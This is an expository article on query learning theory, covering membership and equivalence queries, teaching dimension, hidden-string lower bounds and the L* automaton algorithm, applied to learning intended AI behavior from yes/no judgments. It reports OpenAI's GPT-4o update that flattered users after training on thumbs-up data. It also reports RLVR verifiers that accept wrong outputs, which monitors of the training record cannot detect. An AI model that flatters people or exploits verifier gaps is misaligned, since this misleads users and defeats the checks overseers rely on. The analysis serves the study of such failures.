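# Learning intended behavior from yes/no judgments: what query learning theory implies

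## The setting and the kinds of question

Query learning is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from data. The learner tries to find a rule by asking questions of a judge who knows it, and the theory is about how many questions the learner needs. It matters wherever people can recognize what they want more easily than they can write it down. Someone training a language model is usually in that position, because a rater can approve one answer and reject another without being able to state in advance the rule that separates them.

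The standard framework comes from Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), which illustrates it with a learner who asks questions to find out which poker hands beat which. A case is a pair of five-card hands with no card in common, and the *target rule* is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second. A rule here is the set of cases it allows, so two wordings that allow the same cases express the same rule. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) likewise treats computer programs as sets of input-output behaviors.

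A deck of cards yields about four trillion such pairs. If any set of pairs could be the target, the learner could infer nothing about other pairs from an answer about one, and would have to ask about every pair. Learning becomes feasible when the learner considers only some rules possible. These candidate rules form the *hypothesis class*. Suppose the learner already knows that poker sorts hands into nine categories, from high card to straight flush, that the higher category wins, and how to break ties within a category. It then has to learn only the order of the categories, which leaves 9! = 362,880 candidates. Angluin calls the choice of language for describing candidates crucial to success, but sets it aside and assumes that the language can describe the target.

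### Three kinds of question

A *membership query* is a question about one case. In Angluin's example, the question is whether the hand 2♠ 10♥ Q♥ 2♦ 5♣ beats J♠ 3♥ 4♥ J♥ 2♣. The answer is no, because a pair of jacks beats a pair of twos.

An *equivalence query* is a question about a whole candidate rule. The learner might propose that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. This is wrong, so the judge says no and gives a *counterexample*, a case on which the candidate and the target disagree. One counterexample is the twos against the jacks, which the candidate counts as a win although the first hand loses. Another is a queen-high hand with no matching cards against a jack-high one, which the candidate counts as a loss although the first hand wins. Angluin requires a learning method to succeed whichever counterexample the judge gives, so the guarantees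 do not depend on a helpful judge.

A *restricted equivalence query* is also a question about a whole candidate rule, but the answer is only yes or no. After a "no", the learner knows that the proposal about matching cards fails on at least one of four trillion pairs, but doesn't know which.

Angluin defines four more queries about whole candidates. A subset query tests whether the target allows everything the candidate allows, and a superset query tests whether the candidate allows everything the target allows. A disjointness query tests whether the two share no cases, and an exhaustiveness query tests whether they together cover every case. A "no" to any of these comes with a counterexample, but each query also has a restricted version that returns only "yes" or "no".

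Answers shrink the *version space*, the set of candidate rules that agree with every answer so far. For the poker categories, it starts with 362,880 possible orders. Half of them put a flush above a straight, so a membership query that compares the two leaves 181,440 whatever the answer. A restricted equivalence query about one complete order is much less efficient, because a "no" removes only that order and leaves 362,879. A learner that can ask only this kind of question may have to try every order. For a hidden string, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the string's length.

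Counterexamples can change this completely. In Angluin's majority-vote strategy, the learner proposes the rule that allows a case exactly when more than half of the version space allows it. Any counterexample then proves at least half of the version space wrong, so about log₂ N equivalence queries are enough for N candidates. The snag is that the majority rule need not be one of the candidates, a point that Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, make about rankings. Suppose three orders of the middle categories remain:

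- flush, straight, three of a kind
- straight, three of a kind, flush
- three of a kind, flush, straight

Two of the three rank the flush above the straight, two rank the straight above three of a kind, and two rank three of a kind above the flush. The majority's preferences are therefore circular and don't give a usable ranking of hands. The learner is usually required to propose only rules from the class, and the number of equivalence queries can then be far larger than log₂ N.

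### Counting the answers

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the number of candidate rules sets a minimum number of questions. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of q answers. A learner that must always find the right rule among N candidates needs a different sequence for each one, so 2^q must be at least N, and q at least log₂ N. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, gives this bound for membership queries and adds that randomness barely helps, since a randomized learner that succeeds only three times in four still needs at least log₂ N − 1 questions. A million candidate rules need at least 20 questions, since 2^20 is just over a million, and the poker orders need at least 19.

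For the poker orders, 19 well-chosen comparisons are enough, but many other classes need more than log₂ N. A learner can succeed with about log₂ N questions only if, at each step, some question splits the remaining candidates about evenly. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) attributes the speed of ordinary binary search to the ordering of the problem. For example, someone guessing a number between one and a million can always ask about the midpoint. Without such an ordering, there may be no question that halves the candidates. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) studies classes that do have good enough splits, where the version space shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

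### Exact and approximate learning

In *exact learning*, the learner must stop and name one candidate that matches the target rule on every case. *Probably approximately correct learning*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is less strict. Cases arrive at random from some probability distribution, and a candidate's error is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a case from that distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must name a candidate whose error is at most ε.

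Angluin connects the two standards by replacing equivalence queries with random sampling. A human expert can hardly be expected to confirm a whole rule, so the learner compares its candidate with random cases labeled by the judge and treats any mismatch as a counterexample. In place of its i-th equivalence query, it draws (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) cases, rounded up. A candidate with error above ε agrees with the judge on a random case with probability below 1 − ε, so it passes the whole check with probability below δ/2^i. Over all rounds, the probability that any such candidate passes is at most δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first check takes 369 cases and the tenth takes 993.

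Under the weaker standard, a learner can succeed despite a mistake that rarely shows up. In poker, for example, a learner that takes a straight flush for an ordinary flush can go wrong only when one of the two hands is a straight flush, which happens in fewer than one deal in 30,000. A check of 369 random deals will almost certainly miss the mistake, and by the definition this learner has succeeded. The guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the cases, so the same learner could be wrong on every deal if someone stacked the deck.

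### Teaching sets

A learner uses many of its questions to find out which cases are informative. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) removed the need for this search by letting a helpful teacher who knows the target choose the cases. A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled cases that fits that rule and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most cases.

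Take a software assistant whose owner permits all of three actions, or all but one. The hypothesis class has four rules:

| Rule | Send email | Edit calendar | Delete files | Smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | yes | yes | yes | all three labels |
| No email | no | yes | yes | "email: no" |
| No calendar edits | yes | no | yes | "calendar: no" |
| No deletion | yes | yes | no | "files: no" |

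One label is enough to teach any of the prohibitions. The permissive rule takes three, because each "yes" rules out only one prohibition, so the teaching dimension is 3. With n actions, the teaching dimension is n, one less than the number of rules. Goldman and Kearns show that no class with the same number of rules can have a larger one.

The teaching dimension gives a second lower bound on the number of membership queries. When a learner has identified a rule, its questions and their answers form a teaching set for that rule, so it must have asked at least as many questions as the smallest teaching set contains. The assistant therefore needs three questions in the worst case, even though log₂ 4 is 2. Two questions would be enough if the four rules were the four possible combinations of yes/no answers on two actions.

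Teaching can also be much easier than learning. If the owner is known to forbid exactly one action, a single "no" teaches the rule, but an assistant that has to find the forbidden action may need two questions. To put an upper limit on the learner's questions, Bshouty's survey uses a broader measure, the extended teaching dimension t. This is the smallest number of labels that is always enough to cut the class to at most one candidate, even when the labels come from a rule outside the class. When t is at least 2, a learner needs at most (2t / log₂ t) × log₂ N membership queries.

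### AI feedback as answers to queries

A user who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's response is answering a membership query, with the prompt and the response together as the case. The answer can mislead the learner if the user applies a rule other than the intended one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to the reward signals in training. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes together caused the problem, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. Users were in effect reporting whether they liked a response, which is different from whether it fit the intended rule.

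Braverman and colleagues model feedback after release differently. They treat the deployed model as the candidate rule and a response that a user flags as a counterexample to it. A flag marks the response as wrong without supplying the right one. With two possible labels, the learner loses no information, since ruling out one label leaves only the other. With k possible labels, the number of rounds can grow by a factor of about k log k.

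A pass/fail verdict on a submitted program is closer to a restricted equivalence query, because the program is a candidate rule for every input and the verdict applies to the whole rule. But a pass shows only that the program is right on the tested inputs, whereas a "yes" to an equivalence query would mean it is right on all of them. If the programmer also sees which test failed, the "no" comes with a counterexample, which language models can use well. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models infer regular expressions (compact patterns that describe sets of strings) from labelled strings. Giving the models counterexamples to each proposal, along with steps for reflection and repair, raised success on the hardest tasks from 3.2% to 38.1% in one benchmark and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. Some of that gain came from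 the reflection and repair.

Verdicts of this kind now drive much of the training of reasoning models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a *verifier* checks each response, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running a program against tests, and training makes accepted responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. In the common version, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, each response receives a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) treats these rewards as labels that sort the responses into two sets, as answers to membership queries do. The two readings of a verdict are compatible because they assume different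 targets. A pass answers a restricted equivalence query if the target is the behavior of one program, but it is one membership answer among thousands if the target is the rule for which responses are correct for which prompts.

The one-bit limit applies here too. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that a verdict carries a full bit when half of the responses pass and about 0.54 bits when one in eight does. When all the responses in a group pass or all fail, the group provides no signal for the update.

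An *accepted error*, or false positive, is an output that the verifier accepts although it breaks the target rule, such as a program that passes its tests but fails on an input they omit. What counts as an accepted error depends on the target. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also an accepted error. Verifiers can also reject correct outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers that differed from the key only in how they were written.

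More training against the same verifier does not expose accepted errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a verifier that never rejects a correct response. Their training record includes every prompt, response and verdict, and even the model's parameters and gradients. The verifier gives the same verdicts whether all accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. A monitor that sees only the record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. In query learning terms, the two corresponding rules for correctness both stay in the version space however long training runs. Repeating a query does not help either, because a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes of deployed suites.

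In the proof, the correct rule can be any rule compatible with the verdicts. Excluding any of these rules requires knowledge of the intended task from outside the record. Moya and colleagues get this knowledge from audits, which reveal whether a particular accepted response is correct. An audit is a membership query to a better judge than the verifier. The verifier alone is an *incomplete oracle*, a judge that cannot answer, or does not check, some of the cases that matter.

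We can ask two things about any learner that depends on yes/no judgments, whether it is looking for a string, a program or a person's preferences. The first is its *query complexity*, the number of questions it needs in the worst case to identify any target rule in the class. The second is which *unintended rules* remain possible, meaning rules that agree with every answer given but differ from the target elsewhere.

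## Searching for one hidden string

Suppose the judge accepts exactly one string of n bits. A combination lock works like this, and so does an answer key for a problem with one right answer. The hypothesis class has 2^n rules, one for each string, so the one-bit limit requires at least n queries. But Angluin proved that a learner with only membership queries and restricted equivalence queries needs 2^n − 1 of them in the worst case. The two kinds of query are equivalent for this class, since proposing the rule "only 0110 is allowed" gets the same answer as asking about 0110.

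### The adversary argument

The proof uses a judge who has not picked a string in advance. This judge says no as long as at least two strings remain possible, and only has to make sure that some string fits all the answers. The learner cannot tell the difference, because an honest judge who had picked any string that still fits the answers would have given the same ones.

With n = 4 there are 16 strings. The learner asks about 0000, hears no, and has 15 left. After 14 different questions, all answered no, two strings remain, say 1110 and 1111. If the learner stops and names 1110, the judge can say that the target was 1111. The learner therefore needs a 15th question, although log₂ 16 is only 4. Changing the order of the questions does not help, because each "no" removes only the string asked about.

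With n = 40, the count is 1,099,511,627,775. A program that asks a million questions a second would need almost 13 days. At 60 bits, it would need more than 36,000 years.

If every string is equally likely, the search takes about half as many questions on average as in the worst case, so luck helps only a little. A learner that stops after q questions and then guesses has a (q + 1)/2^n chance of being right, so a million questions about a 40-bit string give it roughly a one-in-a-million chance. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that when some strings are more likely than others, the chance of success is at most the combined probability of the q + 1 most likely strings.

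Counterexamples do not help either if the learner may propose only rules from the class. If it proposes that only 0000 is allowed, the judge can return 0000 as the counterexample, since the candidate allows it and the target does not. Angluin's adversary handles subset and disjointness queries in the same way. A superset query does help, because its counterexample must be a string that the target allows and the candidate does not, and the only such string is the hidden one.

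Even this fails for other classes. Angluin reports one, the double sunflower, that participants in a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, devised in 1987. It has N rules and two lists of N cases each. Rule j allows only case j from the first list, and everything except case j from the second. If the learner makes a superset query about rule 3, the judge can return case 3 from the second list, which removes only rule 3. The judge can also answer disjointness and exhaustiveness queries with uninformative counterexamples, using one extra case that every rule allows and another that no rule allows, respectively. The learner therefore needs N − 1 questions even with all six types of query.

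### Proposing that nothing is allowed

Now suppose the learner can propose any set of strings and receives a counterexample if the set is wrong. If it proposes that no strings are allowed, the counterexample must be the hidden string, because that is the only string the target allows. The learner needs one question instead of 1.1 trillion. Its proposal amounts to asking for an example of an acceptable string, and the reply provides 40 bits of information instead of one.

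Majority vote leads to the same proposal, which allows nothing, because each string is allowed by only one candidate. The counterexample then removes all the candidates but one, so the search takes one proposal, compared with up to 40 if each proposal only halved the candidates.

A learner usually can't list 2^40 candidates and count their votes, but Angluin shows that for some classes it doesn't have to. For example, a rule might require some of 40 switches to be on and others to be off, and leave the rest free. The learner starts by proposing all 80 possible requirements, which contradict each other and so allow no setting. Every counterexample is a setting that the true rule allows, and the learner deletes each requirement that the setting violates. The first counterexample deletes exactly 40 requirements and each later one deletes at least one more, so 42 proposals are always enough.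 Each proposal matches the majority vote of the rules still possible, although the learner never lists them. The hidden string is the special case in which the rule fixes all 40 switches.

### Rules made of ANDs and ORs

Most rules that people write down allow many cases. A common form is an OR of ANDs, such as "release the software if the tests pass and a reviewer approves, or if there is an emergency and the security lead signs". If no condition is negated, the rule is called a *monotone DNF formula*, and each AND is called a term. The example has four variables and two terms.

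Angluin's Theorem 1 gives an efficient way to learn such formulas from equivalence and membership queries. On the release rule it could run as follows:

1. The learner proposes that nothing is allowed. The counterexample is a release with passing tests, an approval and an emergency, but no signature.
2. The learner removes these conditions one at a time and asks a membership query after each removal. Without the tests the answer is no, so it puts them back. Without the approval the answer is also no. Without the emergency the answer is yes, so the emergency was irrelevant. What remains is the first term, "tests and approval".
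3. The learner proposes this term as the whole rule. The counterexample is an emergency with a signature and passing tests. Three more membership queries reduce it to "emergency and signature".
4. The learner proposes both terms together, and the judge says yes.

Learning each term takes one equivalence query and at most one membership query per variable, and the final "yes" takes one more equivalence query. A formula with m terms over v variables therefore takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mv membership queries. The release rule took three equivalence queries and six membership queries.

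Theorem 2 covers learning without counterexamples. With 2n switches grouped into n pairs, every rule in the class allows any setting in which both switches of some pair are on. Each rule also has one extra term, which contains one switch from each pair and allows any setting in which all n of those switches are on. There are 2^n ways to choose these switches, so the class has 2^n rules, each with n + 1 terms.

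The extra term changes the rule's answer for only one setting, where exactly the chosen switches are on. Turning on any other switch as well completes a pair, and the common part of the rule already accepts every setting with a complete pair. So learning this class again means finding one hidden string, even though the rest of the rule is known. A learner limited to membership, subset and restricted equivalence queries needs at least 2^n − 1 of them in the worst case.

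For n = 20, there are 40 variables and 21 terms. With counterexamples, the learner needs at most 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries. Without them, it needs at least 1,048,575 queries. A learner that ignored the extra term would be wrong on one setting in 1.1 trillion, so random testing would almost never reveal the mistake.

### Why some classes need so many membership queries

The ordinary teaching dimension cannot explain why the hidden string is hard to find. Goschin (2012) points out in *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* that a teacher can identify any of these rules with a single label, the "yes" on the accepted string. The learner has difficulty because its queries keep getting the answer "no".

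The extended teaching dimension t captures this because it also counts labels from rules outside the class. One such rule allows nothing. It labels every string "no", and it takes 2^n − 1 of these labels to leave only one candidate. The adversary answered by this rule, even though it is never the target. For any class, a judge can answer by whichever rule, inside the class or outside it, keeps at least two candidates consistent with the answers for longest. The learner then cannot safely stop before it has asked t questions.

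The majority vote also gives an upper bound. The learner works out the majority rule of the current version space, and this rule may lie outside the class. By the definition of t, there is a set of at most t cases whose labels under that rule are consistent with at most one candidate. The learner asks about these cases. If every answer agrees with the majority rule, the one remaining candidate is the target. If an answer disagrees, the learner can rule out at least half of the candidates and start again with the rest. This can happen at most log₂ N times, so about t × log₂ N membership queries are always enough. The number needed is at least the larger of t and log₂ N.

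Bshouty attributes the tighter bound, which saves a factor of about log₂ t, to Moshkov and Hegedüs. The learner asks a question that splits the candidates reasonably well whenever one exists, and otherwise uses the majority rule. For some classes, no method improves on this bound by more than a constant factor. Hegedüs (1995) showed in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* that polynomially many membership queries are enough exactly when t grows polynomially.

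When the learner also has equivalence queries but may propose only rules from the class, the size of the class's *certificates* matters instead, as Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues (1996) showed in *How many queries are needed to learn?* A certificate is a set of labelled cases that proves a rule lies outside the class. If the majority rule is in the class, the learner proposes it, and a counterexample removes half of the candidates. If it isn't, the learner asks about the cases in its certificate. No candidate fits all of those labels, so at least one answer must go against the majority, which again removes half of the candidates. With certificates of size at most c, about c × log₂ N queries are enough. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) later improved this bound.

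Goschin's examples show that adding one rule to a class can greatly change these quantities. For the one-string rules, proving that "nothing is allowed" lies outside the class takes a label for each of the 2^n strings. If that rule is added to the class, any rule still outside must allow at least two strings, so two "yes" labels prove that it is outside, and one equivalence query finds the target. But the teaching dimension rises from 1 to 2^n, because a teacher can convey "nothing is allowed" only by labelling every string. Adding the rule does not help learners that have only membership queries.

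The pattern extends to other kinds of question. *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries* (Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro) defines a single dimension d that applies to any combination of the standard queries. The number of questions needed lies between d and roughly d × ln N. The proof again uses an adversary for the lower bound and a majority vote for the upper bound.

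### Judging unfinished strings

The learner also needs far fewer questions if the judge will say whether a prefix can be completed to an accepted string. To find 0110, the learner asks about 0 and hears yes. It asks about 00 and hears no, so the string begins with 01. It asks about 010 and hears no, so the string begins with 011. It then asks about 0110 and hears yes. Each answer fixes one bit, so n questions are enough for a string of n bits. A 40-bit string takes 40 questions, the minimum possible when each answer gives at most one bit of information.

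Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for language models in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. A generator produces a string of D tokens, one per call, and a verifier judges it. In their simplest case, the generator picks each token at random from 0 and 1, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. If the verifier judges only complete strings, the generator needs 2^D × D calls on average. If the verifier judges every prefix and the generator redraws each rejected token, the average falls to 2D. For D = 40, that is 80 calls instead of about 44 trillion.

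With a larger vocabulary, a perfect judge of prefixes allows an even simpler search that tries every token at every position. The number of checks is at most the vocabulary size times the answer's length. A 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take five million checks, so a generator that proposes likely tokens is still very useful.

Botta and colleagues also show that a search can be hard even with a simple constraint, because the hidden string can be in the generator. The task is to find a string that has an even number of ones and that the generator could produce. The generator behaves normally until the last bit, where it forces an odd number of ones after every prefix except a secret one. The number of calls needed to find that prefix grows exponentially with the string's length.

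But the finer verdicts may be much harder to give. Botta and colleagues consider the knapsack problem of choosing items whose weights add up to an exact total. Anyone can check a finished choice by adding up the weights, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all instances. If a judge could always say whether a partial choice can be completed, the learner could solve the problem with one question per item, so the judge would have to be solving an NP-hard problem. Similarly, a person who can recognize a correct proof may be unable to tell whether a partial proof can be completed.

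In practice, the verifier that judges prefixes is a trained model that makes mistakes. Botta and colleagues trained a verifier to help the language model CodeLlama write test cases for Python functions. When the verifier rejected a prefix, the system erased the last few tokens and tried again. This improved accuracy, diversity and computational efficiency over the usual sampling methods. However, the 2D guarantee does not apply to a trained verifier, and Botta and colleagues expect the verifier's accuracy to depend on how far a prefix lies from the training data.

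### Knowledge from related tasks

A learner can also get information from outside the search. Yueksel studies one that can solve related "source" tasks as well as submit complete answers to a verifier. If all k-bit answers are equally likely, each well-chosen bit from a source task halves the number of verifications needed. For a 40-bit answer, 20 such bits leave at most 1,048,575 verifications, 30 leave at most 1,023, and 40 leave none because the learner then knows the answer.

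Some source tasks don't supply a useful bit. Suppose one task reveals only whether a bit of the answer equals some irrelevant bit. The learner can't infer anything about the answer from this until a second task reveals the irrelevant bit, so it needs two tasks to gain one bit. Yueksel analyzes linear problems, where each task reveals the parity of some set of hidden bits. In these problems, when the learner must always succeed within a fixed budget, this effect accounts for the whole difference between the number of source tasks and the number of bits needed, rounded up.

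The order of work can matter too. With an exact verifier and a fixed set of source tasks, a learner on a fixed budget loses nothing by doing all the source tasks first, as a curriculum does. When the verifier makes mistakes, this order can do worse. In one of Yueksel's examples, the answer is a single bit and the verifier is wrong 1% of the time. The learner gets one verification and one of two hints. Each hint can rule out a different answer, but fails to do so 1% of the time. A learner that verifies first and then picks the hint that tests the favored answer errs 0.01% of the time, compared with about 0.5% at best if it takes the hint first.

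A trained network may also fail to use information it receives. Yueksel trained small transformers on such linear problems and measured how much of the information from the source tasks showed up in their predictions. With 5 underlying bits the networks used all of it, with 7 they used 49%, and with 11 they used none. The models were tiny and had a fixed amount of training, and longer training recovered some of the unused information in a related test. Still, the theory gives the number of questions an ideal learner needs, and a real one may need many more.

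### Are these worst cases artificial?

One could object that nobody has a random 40-bit string in mind. Real rules have structure, and a judgment about one case usually gives information about others. This objection is correct for many classes.

Group testing is a practical example, which Bshouty traces to Robert Dorfman's 1943 proposal for screening American recruits for syphilis. Suppose 10 of 100,000 recruits are infected. Testing them one by one could take nearly 100,000 tests. But a laboratory can mix blood samples and test whether anyone in a group is infected. Repeatedly halving a group that tests positive finds one infected recruit in at most 17 tests, so finding all ten takes at most 170. Pooling takes far fewer tests, even though infected recruits are just as rare, because a "no" clears a whole group instead of one recruit.

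Wang and Dughmi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that the same difficulty can arise from geometry, using rules that draw a straight line across a plane and allow everything on one side. If n points lie along an arc, a line can cut off any one of them from the rest, so a learner that may ask only about these points faces the hidden-string problem and may need about n questions. A learner that may ask about any point in the plane can close in on the line by something like binary search. The number of questions it needs to reach an error of ε then grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

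This freedom does not help with every class. Wang and Dughmi contrast the straight lines with intervals, where the rule allows everything between two unknown endpoints. The interval can be so short that it contains only one of the n points, and questions about any other point get a "no". The number of questions therefore grows like 1/ε even if the learner may ask about any point. With one example from inside the interval, the learner could instead find each endpoint by binary search. That example plays the same role as the counterexample to "nothing is allowed".

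Letting the learner choose its own questions also has a practical drawback. Angluin gives the example of a system that learns to recognize tumors and would have to produce realistic simulated X-rays for an expert to judge. Questions about broader descriptions might be more reasonable in that case.

Prior knowledge also removes the barrier. The adversary argument assumes that all strings are equally plausible, but a pretrained language model assigns some strings higher probability than others. If a model produces the accepted answer once in 100 attempts, it needs about 100 verdicts on average to find it, regardless of the answer's length. For a 40-bit answer, pretraining has in effect supplied about 33 of the bits. The barrier returns when the model very rarely produces the accepted answer, because RLVR has no signal for an update when every response fails.

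The learner can also settle for approximate success. Angluin shows that random labelled cases are enough for probably approximately correct learning of the one-string rules, and that the number needed grows only in proportion to n. For 40-bit strings, 6,145 cases are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the learner sees a "yes", it names that string, and otherwise it names any string it has not seen. But if the cases are drawn evenly from all 2^40 strings, it will almost certainly see only "no" and name the wrong string. That answer still meets the standard, because it disagrees with the target on only two strings. This is fine if rare cases don't matter, but useless if the aim is to find the accepted string.

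So the objection holds when answers about ordinary cases carry information about the unusual ones. It fails when an exception doesn't affect any other answer, like the extra term in Theorem 2. A rule that forbids a single case is just as hard to find, because only yes and no are swapped. The problem can remain even when the rule has a compact description. A finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, can recognize one n-bit string with n + 2 states. The same 2^n − 1 bound therefore applies to learning automata without counterexamples. Angluin's L* algorithm avoids it by combining counterexamples with membership queries.

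## Learning a finite automaton

The L* algorithm is the main success of query learning. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that it can identify any finite automaton using membership and equivalence queries, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the automaton's size and the length of the counterexamples. Engineers now use L* and algorithms based on it to work out how existing software behaves, with the running program supplying the judgments. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) lists uses such as finding bugs in security protocols and checking that a rewritten component behaves like the old one.

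### A rule about deleting files

Suppose a software agent can get a confirmation from its user (c) or delete a file (d). The owner's rule is that each confirmation permits one deletion, but two or more confirmations in a row still permit only one. A case is a history of actions, and the target rule is the set of allowed histories. This set includes cd, ccd and cdcd, but not d, cdd or ccdd.

An automaton with three states keeps track of everything that matters:

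| State | After c | After d | Is the history allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed (start) | confirmed | violated | yes |
| Confirmed | confirmed | unconfirmed | yes |
| Violated | violated | violated | no |

The learner knows the two actions and knows that some finite automaton describes the rule. It doesn't know how many states the automaton has or what they mean.

### Running L* by hand

L* records the judge's answers in an *observation table*. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the answer for the history followed by the continuation. Some rows represent states the learner has discovered, and the others extend those histories by one action. The table is *closed* when every extension has the same entries as some discovered state. The learner can then determine which state each action leads to.

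The learner starts with one state, the empty history, and one column, "nothing more". It asks about the empty history, c and d, and hears yes, yes and no. The row for d matches no discovered state, so d becomes a second state. The learner then asks about dc and dd, and hears no both times. The table is now closed:

| History | Nothing more | State it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | new state |
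| d | no | new state |
| c | yes | empty |
| dc | no | d |
| dd | no | d |

In the candidate from this table, a confirmation changes nothing and a deletion is a permanent violation. This amounts to the rule "never delete", which is wrong even though it fits all five answers.

The learner proposes it in an equivalence query, and the judge returns the counterexample cd. The candidate forbids cd because it treats c as a return to the start, where a deletion is forbidden. Since cd is allowed and d is not, the continuation d separates the history c from the empty history. The learner adds d as a column and fills in the new entries. The row for c now matches no discovered state, so c becomes a third state, and the learner adds its extensions cc and cd:

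| History | Nothing more | Then d | State it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | new state |
| c | yes | yes | new state |
| d | no | no | new state |
| cc | yes | yes | c |
| cd | yes | no | empty |
| dc | no | no | d |
| dd | no | no | d |

This table is closed too, and it gives exactly the owner's automaton. The empty history is the unconfirmed state, c is the confirmed state and d is the violated state. The learner proposes this automaton, and the judge says yes.

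The second table has 14 entries, but some histories appear twice. For example, d followed by nothing is the same history as the empty history followed by d. The learner therefore needs answers about 11 histories: the empty one, c, d, cc, cd, dc, dd, ccd, cdd, dcd and ddd. The whole run takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. A learner could skip the membership query for cd, because the counterexample already gave that answer.

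### Why the table finds the right states

Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation is either allowed after both or forbidden after both. After cd the agent is back where it started, so cd and the empty history lead to the same state. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognize a rule exactly when grouping histories this way produces finitely many groups. The smallest such automaton has one state per group.

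The learner can try only finitely many continuations, so its table may group histories that belong in different states. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) point out in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* that the table never separates histories that belong together. Histories with different rows must lead to different states because some continuation separates them, while matching rows are only a provisional reason to merge histories, as with c and the empty history in the first table. L* therefore never creates a state that the smallest automaton lacks, and each counterexample forces it to split at least one group.

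If confirmations added up without limit, the owner's rule would fall outside the hypothesis class. The automaton would need different states after four and five confirmations, because five deletions are allowed after five but not after four. The same holds for every other pair of numbers, so no finite automaton would have enough states. L* would add another state after every counterexample and never finish.

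### How many questions L* needs

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton, k the number of possible actions and m the length of the longest counterexample. The learner starts with one state and each counterexample reveals at least one more, so it receives at most n − 1 counterexamples. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) adds one equivalence query for the final "yes", for a total of at most n. Learning the confirm-and-delete rule took only two equivalence queries because the learner found the violated state while closing the first table.

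The number of membership queries depends on how the learner uses a counterexample. In the original L*, the learner adds every prefix of the counterexample as a row. For the confirm-and-delete rule, this would have taken 14 membership queries instead of 11. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives the original method's general bound as proportional to kn²m. Long counterexamples therefore require more membership queries, and the learner cannot control their length.

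Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, found a way to extract a single useful suffix. Suppose the judge had rejected "never delete" with the longer counterexample cccccdcc. The learner replaces the beginning of this history with the shorter history that represents the same state in its candidate, and asks whether the result is allowed:

1. The candidate treats the first four actions, cccc, as equivalent to the empty history. Replacing them leaves cdcc, and the answer is yes, as it is for the whole counterexample.
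2. The candidate treats the first six actions, cccccd, as equivalent to d. Replacing them gives dcc, and the answer is no.
3. The candidate treats the first five actions, ccccc, as equivalent to the empty history. Replacing them gives dcc again, which the judge has already rejected.

The answer changes between the fourth and fifth actions, so the candidate is wrong about where the fifth action leads. The continuation dcc is allowed after c but not after the empty history, so the learner adds it as a column. The search is binary, so a counterexample of 1,000 actions takes at most 10 questions and one of a million takes at most 20. According to Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, the search is tricky to implement, and some people have disputed its correctness.

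The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give bounds for this variant. The table has at most n discovered states, each with k extensions, and at most n columns, so filling it takes at most n²(k + 1) membership queries. The searches take at most n log₂ m more. For the confirm-and-delete rule with the counterexample cd, the total is at most 30 membership queries, and only 11 were needed.

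An automaton that accepts only the hidden 40-bit string has 42 states. By the same bounds, L* needs at most 42 equivalence queries and 5,544 membership queries to learn it if no counterexample is longer than 64 symbols. A learner without counterexamples may need over a trillion questions.

Later algorithms have not improved on the growth rate of kn² + n log m. The L# algorithm of Vaandrager and colleagues achieves the same rate without a table, by looking directly for evidence that two histories lead to different states. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) verifies a query bound for L# in the proof checker Agda.

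### Saving questions when violations are permanent

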